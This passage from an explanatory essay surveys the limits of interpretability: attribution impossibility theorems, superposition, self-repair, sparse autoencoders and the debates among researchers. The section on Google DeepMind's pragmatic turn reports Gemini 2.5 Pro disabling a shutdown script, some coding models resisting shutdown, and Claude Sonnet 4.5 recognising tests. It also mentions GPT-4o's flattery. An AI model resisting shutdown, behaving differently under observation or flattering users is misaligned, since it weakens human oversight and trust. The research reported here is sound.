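- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions meeting these conditions can be useless for predicting what would happen if a feature changed. For example, two models might score applicants on income alone. Both give a score of 0 to the baseline, an income of zero, and 5 to an applicant who earns £30,000. The first model's score keeps rising with income, while the second's peaks at £25,000 and is already falling at £30,000. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be 5 in both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would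 raise or lower their score.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user relies only on the scores of a complete and linear method to decide between two ways a model might respond to small changes in one feature, such as rising or falling. The user's worst-case chance of being right when the first is true, plus their worst-case chance when the second is true, can't exceed 1. A coin toss already reaches that limit, since it has a one-half chance of being right in each case.

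The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case in question and that the baseline includes values further away. It also assumes that the possible models include certain functions made of straight-line pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The proof keeps a model's behaviour the same near the case and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

This problem might not have arisen in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images, and tested the methods on 20 examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at showing which way to change a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Methods based only on small changes, such as LIME, could do better on the simpler tables, but all the methods were about as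 good as guessing on images.

The results don't apply to every kind of explanation. Most attribution methods work for linear models, and the slope of the output at the original input correctly gives the effect of small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed inputs, which they found could outperform many methods that are more complicated.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate theorem about ranking closely related features by importance. Suppose two equally good lending models use an applicant's salary and tax payments, which usually rise and fall together, but one model relies more on salary and the other more on tax. If a ranking orders the two features faithfully for each model, the order changes between models and the ranking isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features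 unranked against each other, which makes it incomplete. The theorem limits rankings meant to hold across several models, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining either model on its own.

### Accurate and trusted systems

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The theorem concerns what a system can do, but is easy to mistake for a limit on explanation. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

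One of their examples is an AI system that judges whether programs always finish running. They construct a program, G, that receives another program, P, and a record of the AI system's work on P. G follows two rules:

1. If the record doesn't show the AI system correctly following its own steps and concluding that P always finishes, G stops immediately.
2. If it does, G runs P on the same input that G received, and returns a different answer from P's.

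If the AI system is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs P only when P is certain to finish. Anyone who trusts the AI system can therefore conclude that G always finishes. If the AI system also reached this conclusion, someone could give G its own code and the record of that conclusion. By the second rule, G would then have to return a different answer from the one it returns, which is impossible. So an accurate AI system can never conclude that G always finishes, although the people who trust it can.

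The theorem applies whether or not people understand the system, because trust could come from proofs, tests or both. It doesn't rule out explaining such a system completely. It matters more for guarantees, because a system guaranteed never to give a false answer must leave some problems unsolved. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for AI systems that judge whether programs ever enter a harmful state, a task people may want AI to perform. They call their results worst-case and accept that a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. If developers teach the AI system the answer for G, the construction produces a new program that the new version fails on.

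### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that no method can shorten every possible model without losing information. Under standard assumptions, they also show that no fast method can find the smallest explanation or the smallest circuit in every network. Nobody can safely rely on SHAP or Integrated Gradients alone to tell an applicant what to change. A regulator that required companies to supply the shortest accurate explanation of every decision could be asking for something no computer can reliably find in time.

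But none of the theorems identifies a trained network, or a decision by one, that people can't explain. To prove that a decision can't be explained, someone would have to define how much a person can understand and then show that every accurate account of the decision exceeds that limit. Yampolskiy may well be right that such decisions exist, especially for AI far more capable than people, because it would be surprising if every calculation a machine could perform had an explanation simple enough for a human reader. It is much less clear whether the decisions people most need to understand are among those that can't be explained.

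Imperfect explanations are still possible. A researcher might give a simple account of a network along with a proven limit on how often it is wrong, or a team might divide up an account that is too long for one person to follow. Developers might also train networks to be easier to explain. How well these approaches work depends on how much regularity training leaves in a network and whether researchers can find it.

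## The argument that large neural networks are too complex to explain fully

Even without a theorem, people can doubt that anyone will fully explain a large language model, because researchers who have tried have run into practical obstacles. People can understand some parts of large networks, but these networks also store features on top of one another, depend on many special cases, and often keep working when a researcher removes a part to see what it does.

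Partly for these reasons, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to explain whole networks. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Others in the field still think a full explanation is worth attempting.

### Superposition

Each neuron in the distance network has one job. A language model has too few neurons to give each feature its own, so training can instead give each feature its own combination of neuron values, which is how superposition arises.

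Suppose three features, A, B and C, share two neurons. (The values here are the neurons' totals, before any step that replaces negative numbers with zero.) Each feature sets the two neurons to a different pair of values:

A = (1, 0)  
B = (−0.5, 0.87)  
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If several features are active, their values are added together. A later neuron calculates how strongly one feature is active by multiplying the two values by that feature's pair, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. When only B is active, the total for B is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The totals for A and C are −0.5, so they become 0.

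| Active features | Neuron values | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the readings are exactly right. When two are active, they interfere, and each appears at half strength. When three are active, they cancel out completely, so later neurons receive the same input as if none were active.

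Interference between features matters little if the features are rarely active. If three features are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together half the time. Most names and topics seldom come up in text, so a language model can store many extra features with little interference.

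This makes the model harder to explain. The first neuron is at 1 for A and at −0.5 for either B or C, so it has no single meaning. The meaning lies in the directions of the arrows, which the weights don't label. With two neurons, a researcher could plot the values for many inputs and see three spokes. But a layer of a language model may have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a vast number of directions that barely overlap. Every reading may then include a little interference from many other features, which an account that treats the features as separate will leave out.

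Superposition also hides larger patterns. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, studies of image networks found many kinds of large-scale structure, including small designs that recur throughout a network. The extensive superposition in language models has made similar structure much harder to find. Such patterns would let people describe a network without listing every feature, much as a doctor can describe a body in terms of organs. Nanda's team also singles out cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over several layers, so a researcher who examines each layer separately may miss it.

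None of this makes a network inherently unexplainable. Anyone who knows the three directions in the example can explain both neurons completely, including how the features interfere. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to find such directions, but the autoencoders still leave part of a model's activity unexplained.

### The long tail of special cases

When researchers make a sparse autoencoder larger, it picks up concepts that were previously part of the unexplained remainder. Nanda's team takes this as a sign that the remainder isn't just interference. They think networks have some prominent, readable structure, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. In their view, most successes in interpretability came from studying the readable structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest.

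English plurals are an example of such a tail. "Add an s" covers most nouns, and a few more rules cover "boxes" and "cities", but a learner more or less has to memorise "children", "oxen", "sheep" and "criteria". A model that predicts text well needs all of these, along with similar exceptions in law, chemistry, slang and everything else people write about.

Rarely used rules can make an explanation that covers nearly all cases much longer than one that covers half of them. Suppose a model relies on a million rules, each case falls under one rule, and the second most common rule covers half as many cases as the first, the third covers a third as many as the first, and so on. The 1,000 most common rules would cover about 52 per cent of cases, but covering 99 per cent would take about 866,000 rules. Nobody knows whether the rules in a real model follow this pattern, but many things in language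 do, including word frequencies, which follow it approximately.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, that rare cases matter most for safety. A summary of a model's main features omits them, yet dangerous behaviour often occurs in unusual situations. They also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that looking for explanations can lead people to focus on general patterns and overlook exceptions. So an explanation that covers 99 per cent of cases might make its readers less alert to the remaining 1 per cent.

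### Self-repair

Removing h2 from the distance network gives a clear result because nothing else in the network reacts. In larger networks, other parts may compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose part P supplies 4 points towards the right answer, and part Q supplies max(0, 3 − P):

| What the researcher removes | P | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
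| P | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose part P of a network supplies all 4 points of a total, and part Q supplies 3 points only when P is removed. Removing P lowers the total by only 1, and removing Q alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests one part at a time will underestimate P and conclude that Q is useless. Testing combinations would solve the problem here, but 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

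A researcher could also remove P and watch Q rise from 0 to 3. Self-repair therefore doesn't make a network impossible to explain, but it weakens the main experiment for checking explanations. Nanda's team says self-repair prevents them from getting clean information from such tests.

People who make this argument also mention a difficulty that has grown as companies use language models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, usually with some element of chance, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. An agent that writes 10,000 words of reasoning and commands has run the network at least 10,000 times, with the results of its commands added to the input along the way. An explanation of one run therefore covers only a tiny part of what the agent did. *The limited upside of interpretability*,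 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that there may be no quicker way to predict such a process in detail than to let it happen.

### AI as a complex system

Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models, like the weather and the human mind, are complex systems in which huge numbers of weak connections together produce behaviour that no single part has. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott would likewise study AI models from the top down, starting with broad patterns of behaviour and internal activity instead of building up from neurons and circuits.

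Proponents also base their argument on the size of the models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Explaining the model fully would therefore mean shrinking it by a factor of more than a billion. If anyone could do this, they say, the model was probably far bigger than it needed to be.

The argument that large networks are too complex to explain fully is weaker than it looks, because training doesn't search for the smallest possible model. A network might store the products of every pair of numbers up to 1,000, a million entries in all, when the whole table could be described as "it multiplies them". A full explanation can also be long. Olah, for example, hopes for code as long as the core of Linux. But size does make a short explanation of everything a language model does less likely,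 since much of what it has learned is separate facts about the world.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a list of disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different set of texts it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, that handled one particular task. Those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format, so other parts must have been involved. They conclude that the returns from over a decade of interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent".

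They favour representation engineering instead, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This involves looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a general trait, such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening them. They say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. They also say that models often behave much the same after losing an entire layer, which suggests to them that the overall organisation matters more than the parts.

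Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases also applies to representation engineering. A single pattern for "honesty" leaves out even more of a model than a list of circuits does, and it could easily miss the one situation in which the model lies. The comparison with weather has a similar weakness. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because the differences between them average out, but the special cases in a language model may not, because an attacker can search for a harmful one and trigger it on purpose. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that they don't claim to explain a model fully and that developers can test directly whether the method makes it safer. This is a reasonable defence of representation engineering as a tool, but it gives up on explaining the rare cases.

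### Ruling out hidden structure

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the attempt to understand networks completely. A commenter replied with another argument against full explanation, asking what complete understanding would mean and considering three answers.

A full explanation might require that one person be able to answer any question about the model without handing the work to another system. The commenter thinks this is impossible because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, more than any human mind can hold.

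The commenter thinks the person would still need all the detail, even with enough time to study the relevant parts of the model for each question. To be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. Suppose someone has found that two neurons in a network of 1,000 compute the distance between two numbers, and they want to know whether the network ever returns a negative number. Those two neurons never produce one, but a handful of the other 998 might subtract 100 from the output whenever x1 is close to 7,777.

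Perhaps good but inconclusive arguments would be enough. The commenter used to be more hopeful about these, but says they are difficult in practice because of self-repair and "negative heads", components that push against an answer other components support. The commenter adds that settling for inconclusive arguments is not very different from what Nanda's team proposes.

The second step is more demanding than necessary, because a person can rule out interference from the other 998 neurons without understanding them. If their weights are so small that together they can never change the output by more than 0.1, then the network never returns anything below −0.1, whatever those neurons compute. Verification tools calculate limits of this kind, but for a large model the limits may be too loose to settle the question, and a person who relies on a program for them has delegated part of the answer.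 The argument is convincing about what one person can know unaided, but less so when that person has a reliable calculator and a narrow question.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its goal

Nanda's team had hoped that sparse autoencoders would let people read any activity inside a model. They spent much of 2024 on the method, largely trying to reduce the error it leaves. They say they learned little because they had no idea how small the error needed to be, or what reducing it would let them do. By the end of 2025 they were disappointed with their own and others' progress towards complete explanation, and thought complete explanation was still far out of reach. They don't rule it out, and they describe it as one bet among several.

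They now begin with a practical problem whose solution would make very advanced AI safer. They then choose a "proxy task", a smaller problem on today's models that shows whether a method works, and they try the simplest methods first. In one project, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment where it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after instructions to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was treating the maths and the shutdown as conflicting instructions. When they stated that the shutdown came first, it always complied. They never had to look at a single neuron. (Another research group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

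Nanda and his colleagues take their leading example of partial understanding from Anthropic. Anthropic's tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising tests, then subtracted that pattern while the model worked. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had a very incomplete picture of the model, and the simple subtraction did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. The result could be misleading, because the pattern might have included something related to misbehaviour itself, so that removing it caused some of the increase. Nanda and his colleagues doubt this happened, but they say researchers need to check for it.

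*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, another forum essay, criticises the change, arguing that understanding a model and changing its behaviour are separate aims that need separate measures. If researchers judge interpretability by whether it does better on a practical task than methods that need fewer resources, they will keep the work that wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Nanda's team answers that a proxy task can itself be about understanding. For example, a researcher can use an explanation to predict what a small change to a prompt will do, then test the prediction.

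### The case for continuing

Gao compares practical methods with adding print commands to a program to find a bug. Each command shows one value, and the programmer has to guess the rest. A debugger shows everything the program is doing step by step, and often reveals at once that several of those guesses were wrong. Gao thinks a full explanation would help in the same way when two accounts of a model, such as that it is honest or that it is only pretending to be, predict the same behaviour.

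A developer who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working. Gao expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so he values knowledge that would still apply to it. Another commenter on his post thought deeper understanding might ease Hubinger's worry about training models against interpretability tools, because developers could find the source of a fault and correct it there.

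Gao also rejects the claim that ambitious research cannot measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the circuit still performs its task. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign of plenty of room to improve, but it also shows how far the field is from a full explanation. He points to recent small models, trained to be easy to interpret, in which researchers have found much simpler circuits than before.

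In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies to people who think complexity makes interpretability hopeless. He argues that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", and should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without giving up. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, adds in *on optimism for interpretability* that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and internal activity. Thousands of times a day, they can rerun a model from exactly the same state with one part changed, which biologists can't do with an animal.

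Access helps with experiments, but it doesn't produce an explanation by itself, as Lillicrap and Kording pointed out. Two of Potts's adjectives also need qualifying. An agent that browses the internet isn't closed, because what it does depends on what it finds there. And people design a network's training more than the network itself, which is why Amodei repeats Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

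Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has achieved nothing. In 2013, two researchers used a new method of explaining image classifiers to design a better one, and later work on circuits inspired new kinds of language model. He is much less positive about its value for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding any circuit behind it. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term.

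### Building models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed in 2019 that people stop trying to explain black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use models they can understand from the start. She reasoned that people could replace a black box with any explanation that matched it perfectly. An imperfect explanation is wrong about some cases, possibly including the case of the person affected by the decision.

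She also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. For data in tables, such as criminal records or loan applications, she argued that a careful search often finds a simple model that predicts about as well as a complicated one. In her best-known example, a few if-then rules based on a person's age, sex and number of previous offences predict whether they will be arrested again about as accurately as the secret COMPAS program. Where a model like this exists, a court has little reason to accept an opaque one and then try to explain it.

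Text and images are harder, because no single word or pixel means much. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. His remark suggests that short lists of rules won't work, but large models might still be trained to be easier to understand.

Researchers have made some progress on such models, but in December 2025 Nanda's team saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. Gao, who works on them, accepts that his current method can't reach that size. He hopes to build a fully readable model about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and then use what he learns to build a readable GPT-2. He also suggests linking a readable model to an existing one for a narrow range of inputs, so that people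 could understand part of the larger model. Rudin's proposal is already practical for many decisions based on tables of data, but for large language models it remains a research goal.

### What the two sides dispute

Much of this argument is about what "full" means. Gao says that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding and that researchers can make progress without one. The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure takes it to mean being certain of the answer to any question. Nanda asks for far less. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, summarises Nanda's hope as picking up 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses 90 per cent of the time, and combining that with other safety methods. Gao, the commenter and Nanda could therefore agree about what researchers know of a particular model and still disagree about whether anyone had explained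 it.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's post raised another possibility, that researchers might find a correct explanation for each small group of inputs but none that covers all of them. The distance network has two such partial explanations, "x1 minus x2" and "x2 minus x1", which combine into one. If a network had a million partial explanations that didn't combine, people could explain any single decision, which might satisfy a loan applicant, but they couldn't give a regulator a general account of how the network decides.

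The sides also disagree about whether newer and larger models will be easier to explain. Olah predicted in 2019 that networks would become clearer as they improved, at least up to about human level. Nanda's team agrees that newer models are more rewarding to study, because they show behaviour that older ones didn't, such as recognising tests, but it thinks longer tasks and the use of tools have made that behaviour harder to trace back to the network. The team also doubts that studying very small models reveals much about large ones, since their quirks may not carry over. Gao's plan, by contrast, depends on patterns found in small models recurring in larger ones and making them quicker to explain.

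AI could also do much of the research. A commenter who supports Gao thinks ambitious research should count as promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. With that help, researchers might work through a long tail that no human team could finish. The commenter who worried about hidden structure would still object that people who rely on another system to explain the model don't understand it themselves.

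## How much of a large language model has been explained so far

Researchers have traced a few simple behaviours in small language models almost completely. In large models they have found millions of features, but they don't yet know how most of them work together. Nobody has a single figure for how much of a model has been explained, because some researchers count tasks while others count weights or prompts.

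### Early circuits

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how a small language model picks the right name in sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". The next word should be "Anna", since Tom is giving the bill. Language models contain layers of neurons, much like those in the distance network, and layers of attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. The circuit for this task had more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, each carrying one number, so explaining this small piece of grammar involved at least 1,600 channels. Wang and colleagues didn't try to explain the neurons.

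A simpler circuit continues repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, the next letter is probably C. In a model with two layers of attention heads and no neurons, researchers found two kinds of head that predict this together:

1. A head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the letter before it. The position of C now carries the information "comes after B".
2. At the second B, a head in the next layer searches for a position with that information, finds C and makes C more likely as the next letter.

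Removing such heads made the model worse at using earlier text to predict what comes next. Larger models continue patterns in a similar way, but their extra layers and neurons make the mechanism more complex.

### How researchers check a circuit

To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the model can still perform the task. They also disable only the circuit, and if the model then fails, the circuit is necessary.

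Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which for each word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 100 per cent gives a loss of 0, 86 per cent gives about 0.15, and 50 per cent gives about 0.69.

Disabling a part means replacing its value with another, and the result can depend on which value is chosen. In the distance network, h1 seemed sufficient for 7 and 3 because the network still returns 4 when h2 is set to zero, but that is only because h2 is already zero for this pair. If a researcher instead sets h2 to its average over random pairs of numbers between 0 and 100, about 16.7, the network returns 20.7.

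A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, checks an explanation of what a part does. Researchers replace the part's value with one from another input that should work equally well if the explanation is right. If the explanation is that h1 only registers that the first number is larger, its value for 9 and 1 should also work for 7 and 3. But that value is 8, so the network returns 8 instead of 4, and the explanation fails. If the explanation is that h1 gives the difference when the first number is larger, researchers would take the value from a pair such as 9 and 5, and the output would stay at 4.

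In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Other parts of the model may handle unusual cases or provide a second route to the same answer. Each percentage covers only one of the model's many behaviours.

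Since every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, as Gao admits, the results below come from weaker ones.

### Weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the models themselves simpler by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. They gradually reduced the number kept until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had just a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

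The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 while every other part of the model stayed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

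The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. It works in three steps:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. A positive value leads the model to write a double mark, and a negative value leads it to write a single one.

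The model does the task almost perfectly when only these circuits work normally. It performs far worse when they are removed and everything else is left in place.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A channel detects each opening bracket, an attention head averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and a second head responds only if the average is high enough. Averaging is an unreliable way to count because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 40 symbols give an average of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on the original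 task, because nobody had noticed the mistake before.

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, spending about a day on each. Twenty tasks are also a tiny part of what even a small model does. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its nodes have other roles in other kinds of text. Gao has since written that neurons and connections picked at random are generally much harder to understand than those in the circuits his team isolated.

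In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero simplifies the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both simpler circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run.

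Gao hopes to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. To do this, the team trains the sparse model with a translator at each layer that converts one model's activity into the other's. It has only preliminary results from this method so far.

### Explaining single weights

Gao's team began with tasks and looked for the weights involved. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, began with individual weights and asked whether a short rule could describe when each one matters, across all the kinds of text a model learned from. They automated the work:

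1. A program sets one weight to zero and records where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most.
2. A language model reads those passages and writes about 100 candidate rules. One weight, for example, mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".
3. The program tests each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, so the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply reduces the increase to 0.009, or by 10 per cent. A rule passes only if the first percentage is at least 75 and the second is at most 25. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applies would pass for every weight.

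A rule can pass by describing accidental patterns in one sample of text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also required it to pass reliably across ten new samples. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed, among those they sampled from the models' neuron layers:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
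| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule. The table also shows that the number of explained weights depends heavily on how the rules are checked. Checking the rules only on the original text would have given a count 30 times as high for Pythia-70m.

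These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so even the 15 per cent is only partly explained. The figures for ordinary models don't prove that those models can't be explained. Under superposition, a single weight may play a part in many features, so researchers might do better to study a unit other than the weight.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers most often look for features in ordinary models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the values of a group of neurons, h. It works in two steps:

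1. An encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, z. Each number says how active one candidate feature is, and most of them are zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results. This gives ĥ, a reconstruction of the original neuron values.

Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

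The first term is the reconstruction error, found by squaring the difference for each neuron and adding up the squares. The second is a penalty that favours using few features, and λ sets its strength.

In the earlier example of superposition, features A, B and C shared two neurons. When only B is active, the neurons are at −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder that has learned all three directions assigns 0 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, and rebuilds the neuron values exactly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1. But assigning 0.95 to B lowers the loss to 0.0975, because the error rises to 0.0025 while the penalty falls to 0.095. So training makes features look weaker than they are. Some newer designs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active.

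Another problem arises when A and B are both active and the neurons are at 0.5 and 0.87. Using both features at full strength adds a penalty of 0.2. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the same values with one feature and a penalty of only 0.1. It then uses a feature that the original network doesn't have, even though its reconstruction is perfect. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

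Similar problems occur in real models. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train two autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Common, clear features tend to appear both times, while rare ones vary. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive at "short" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word. Anyone using the general feature to find every word starting with S would then miss "short".

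To see how much of a model's ability an autoencoder preserves, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original values and let the model continue. They compare the result with the loss when they remove that part of the model's activity altogether:

share recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

A high score on this measure can hide a large loss of ability. Suppose the original loss is 2, removing the part raises it to 6, and the reconstruction brings it down to 2.4. The reconstruction has recovered 3.6 of the 4-point increase, or 90 per cent, but the remaining rise from 2 to 2.4 means that the probability the model gives to the correct word typically falls by about a third.

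Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't reliably make it more useful either, which fits the disappointing experience of Google DeepMind's team. Barez and colleagues describe comparisons in which a simpler tool, a probe, was better than autoencoders at detecting concepts. To make a probe, researchers collect texts with and without a concept and train a small classifier to distinguish them by the model's internal activity. A probe can only look for a concept researchers chose in advance, so autoencoders are still better for finding unexpected features.

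### Labelling features automatically

A sparse autoencoder finds features but doesn't label them, and people can't label millions of them by hand. In a common method, one language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and suggests a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another model uses only this description to predict how active the feature will be in new passages. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

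A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the larger model uses the feature. To test that, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes as the label suggests. Barez and colleagues also worry that one labelling model may repeat the same mistake across every feature. Several people working separately would be less likely to do that.

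### Attribution graphs

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features wouldn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between features on a single prompt. It produces a diagram called an attribution graph. Barez and colleagues explain the method roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a set of features to do the work of the model's neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.
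2. They put these features in place of the neurons and keep the original attention heads. The result is called a replacement model.
3. They run the original model on a prompt and record which earlier words each attention head drew on. They fix the replacement model's attention to match and, at each layer, add a correction for whatever the features get wrong.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, then leave out the weakest connections.

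Holding the attention fixed makes the calculation in step 4 much simpler. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the later feature's activation. Adding up the contributions shows where most of that activation came from.

The replacement model can match the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because of the corrections. Suppose a layer's true output is 10 and the features produce 8. The correction supplies the missing 2, and the graph doesn't show where that 2 came from. The graph also doesn't show why the attention heads drew on some words and not others.

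Results without such corrections give a better idea of how much the features capture. In one 18-layer model, a full replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only about half of the prompts. If each word matched independently at that rate, ten words in a row would match about once in a thousand attempts. Researchers have tested the method mainly on short texts and small models. The features capture factual recall and grammar better than arithmetic or complex reasoning.

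The method also takes a lot of computation. Because each feature can add to every later layer, doubling the number of layers makes the set of features almost four times as large. Training one set for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights, took roughly 3,800 hours on an advanced AI chip. Researchers can reuse a trained set for any number of prompts, but few have applied the method so far.

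### Reading internal activity as words

Some methods translate a model's internal activity directly into words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to activity from partway through the model. That step turns activity into a probability for each word, so the result shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. But the middle layers may store information in a form that the final step can't decode.

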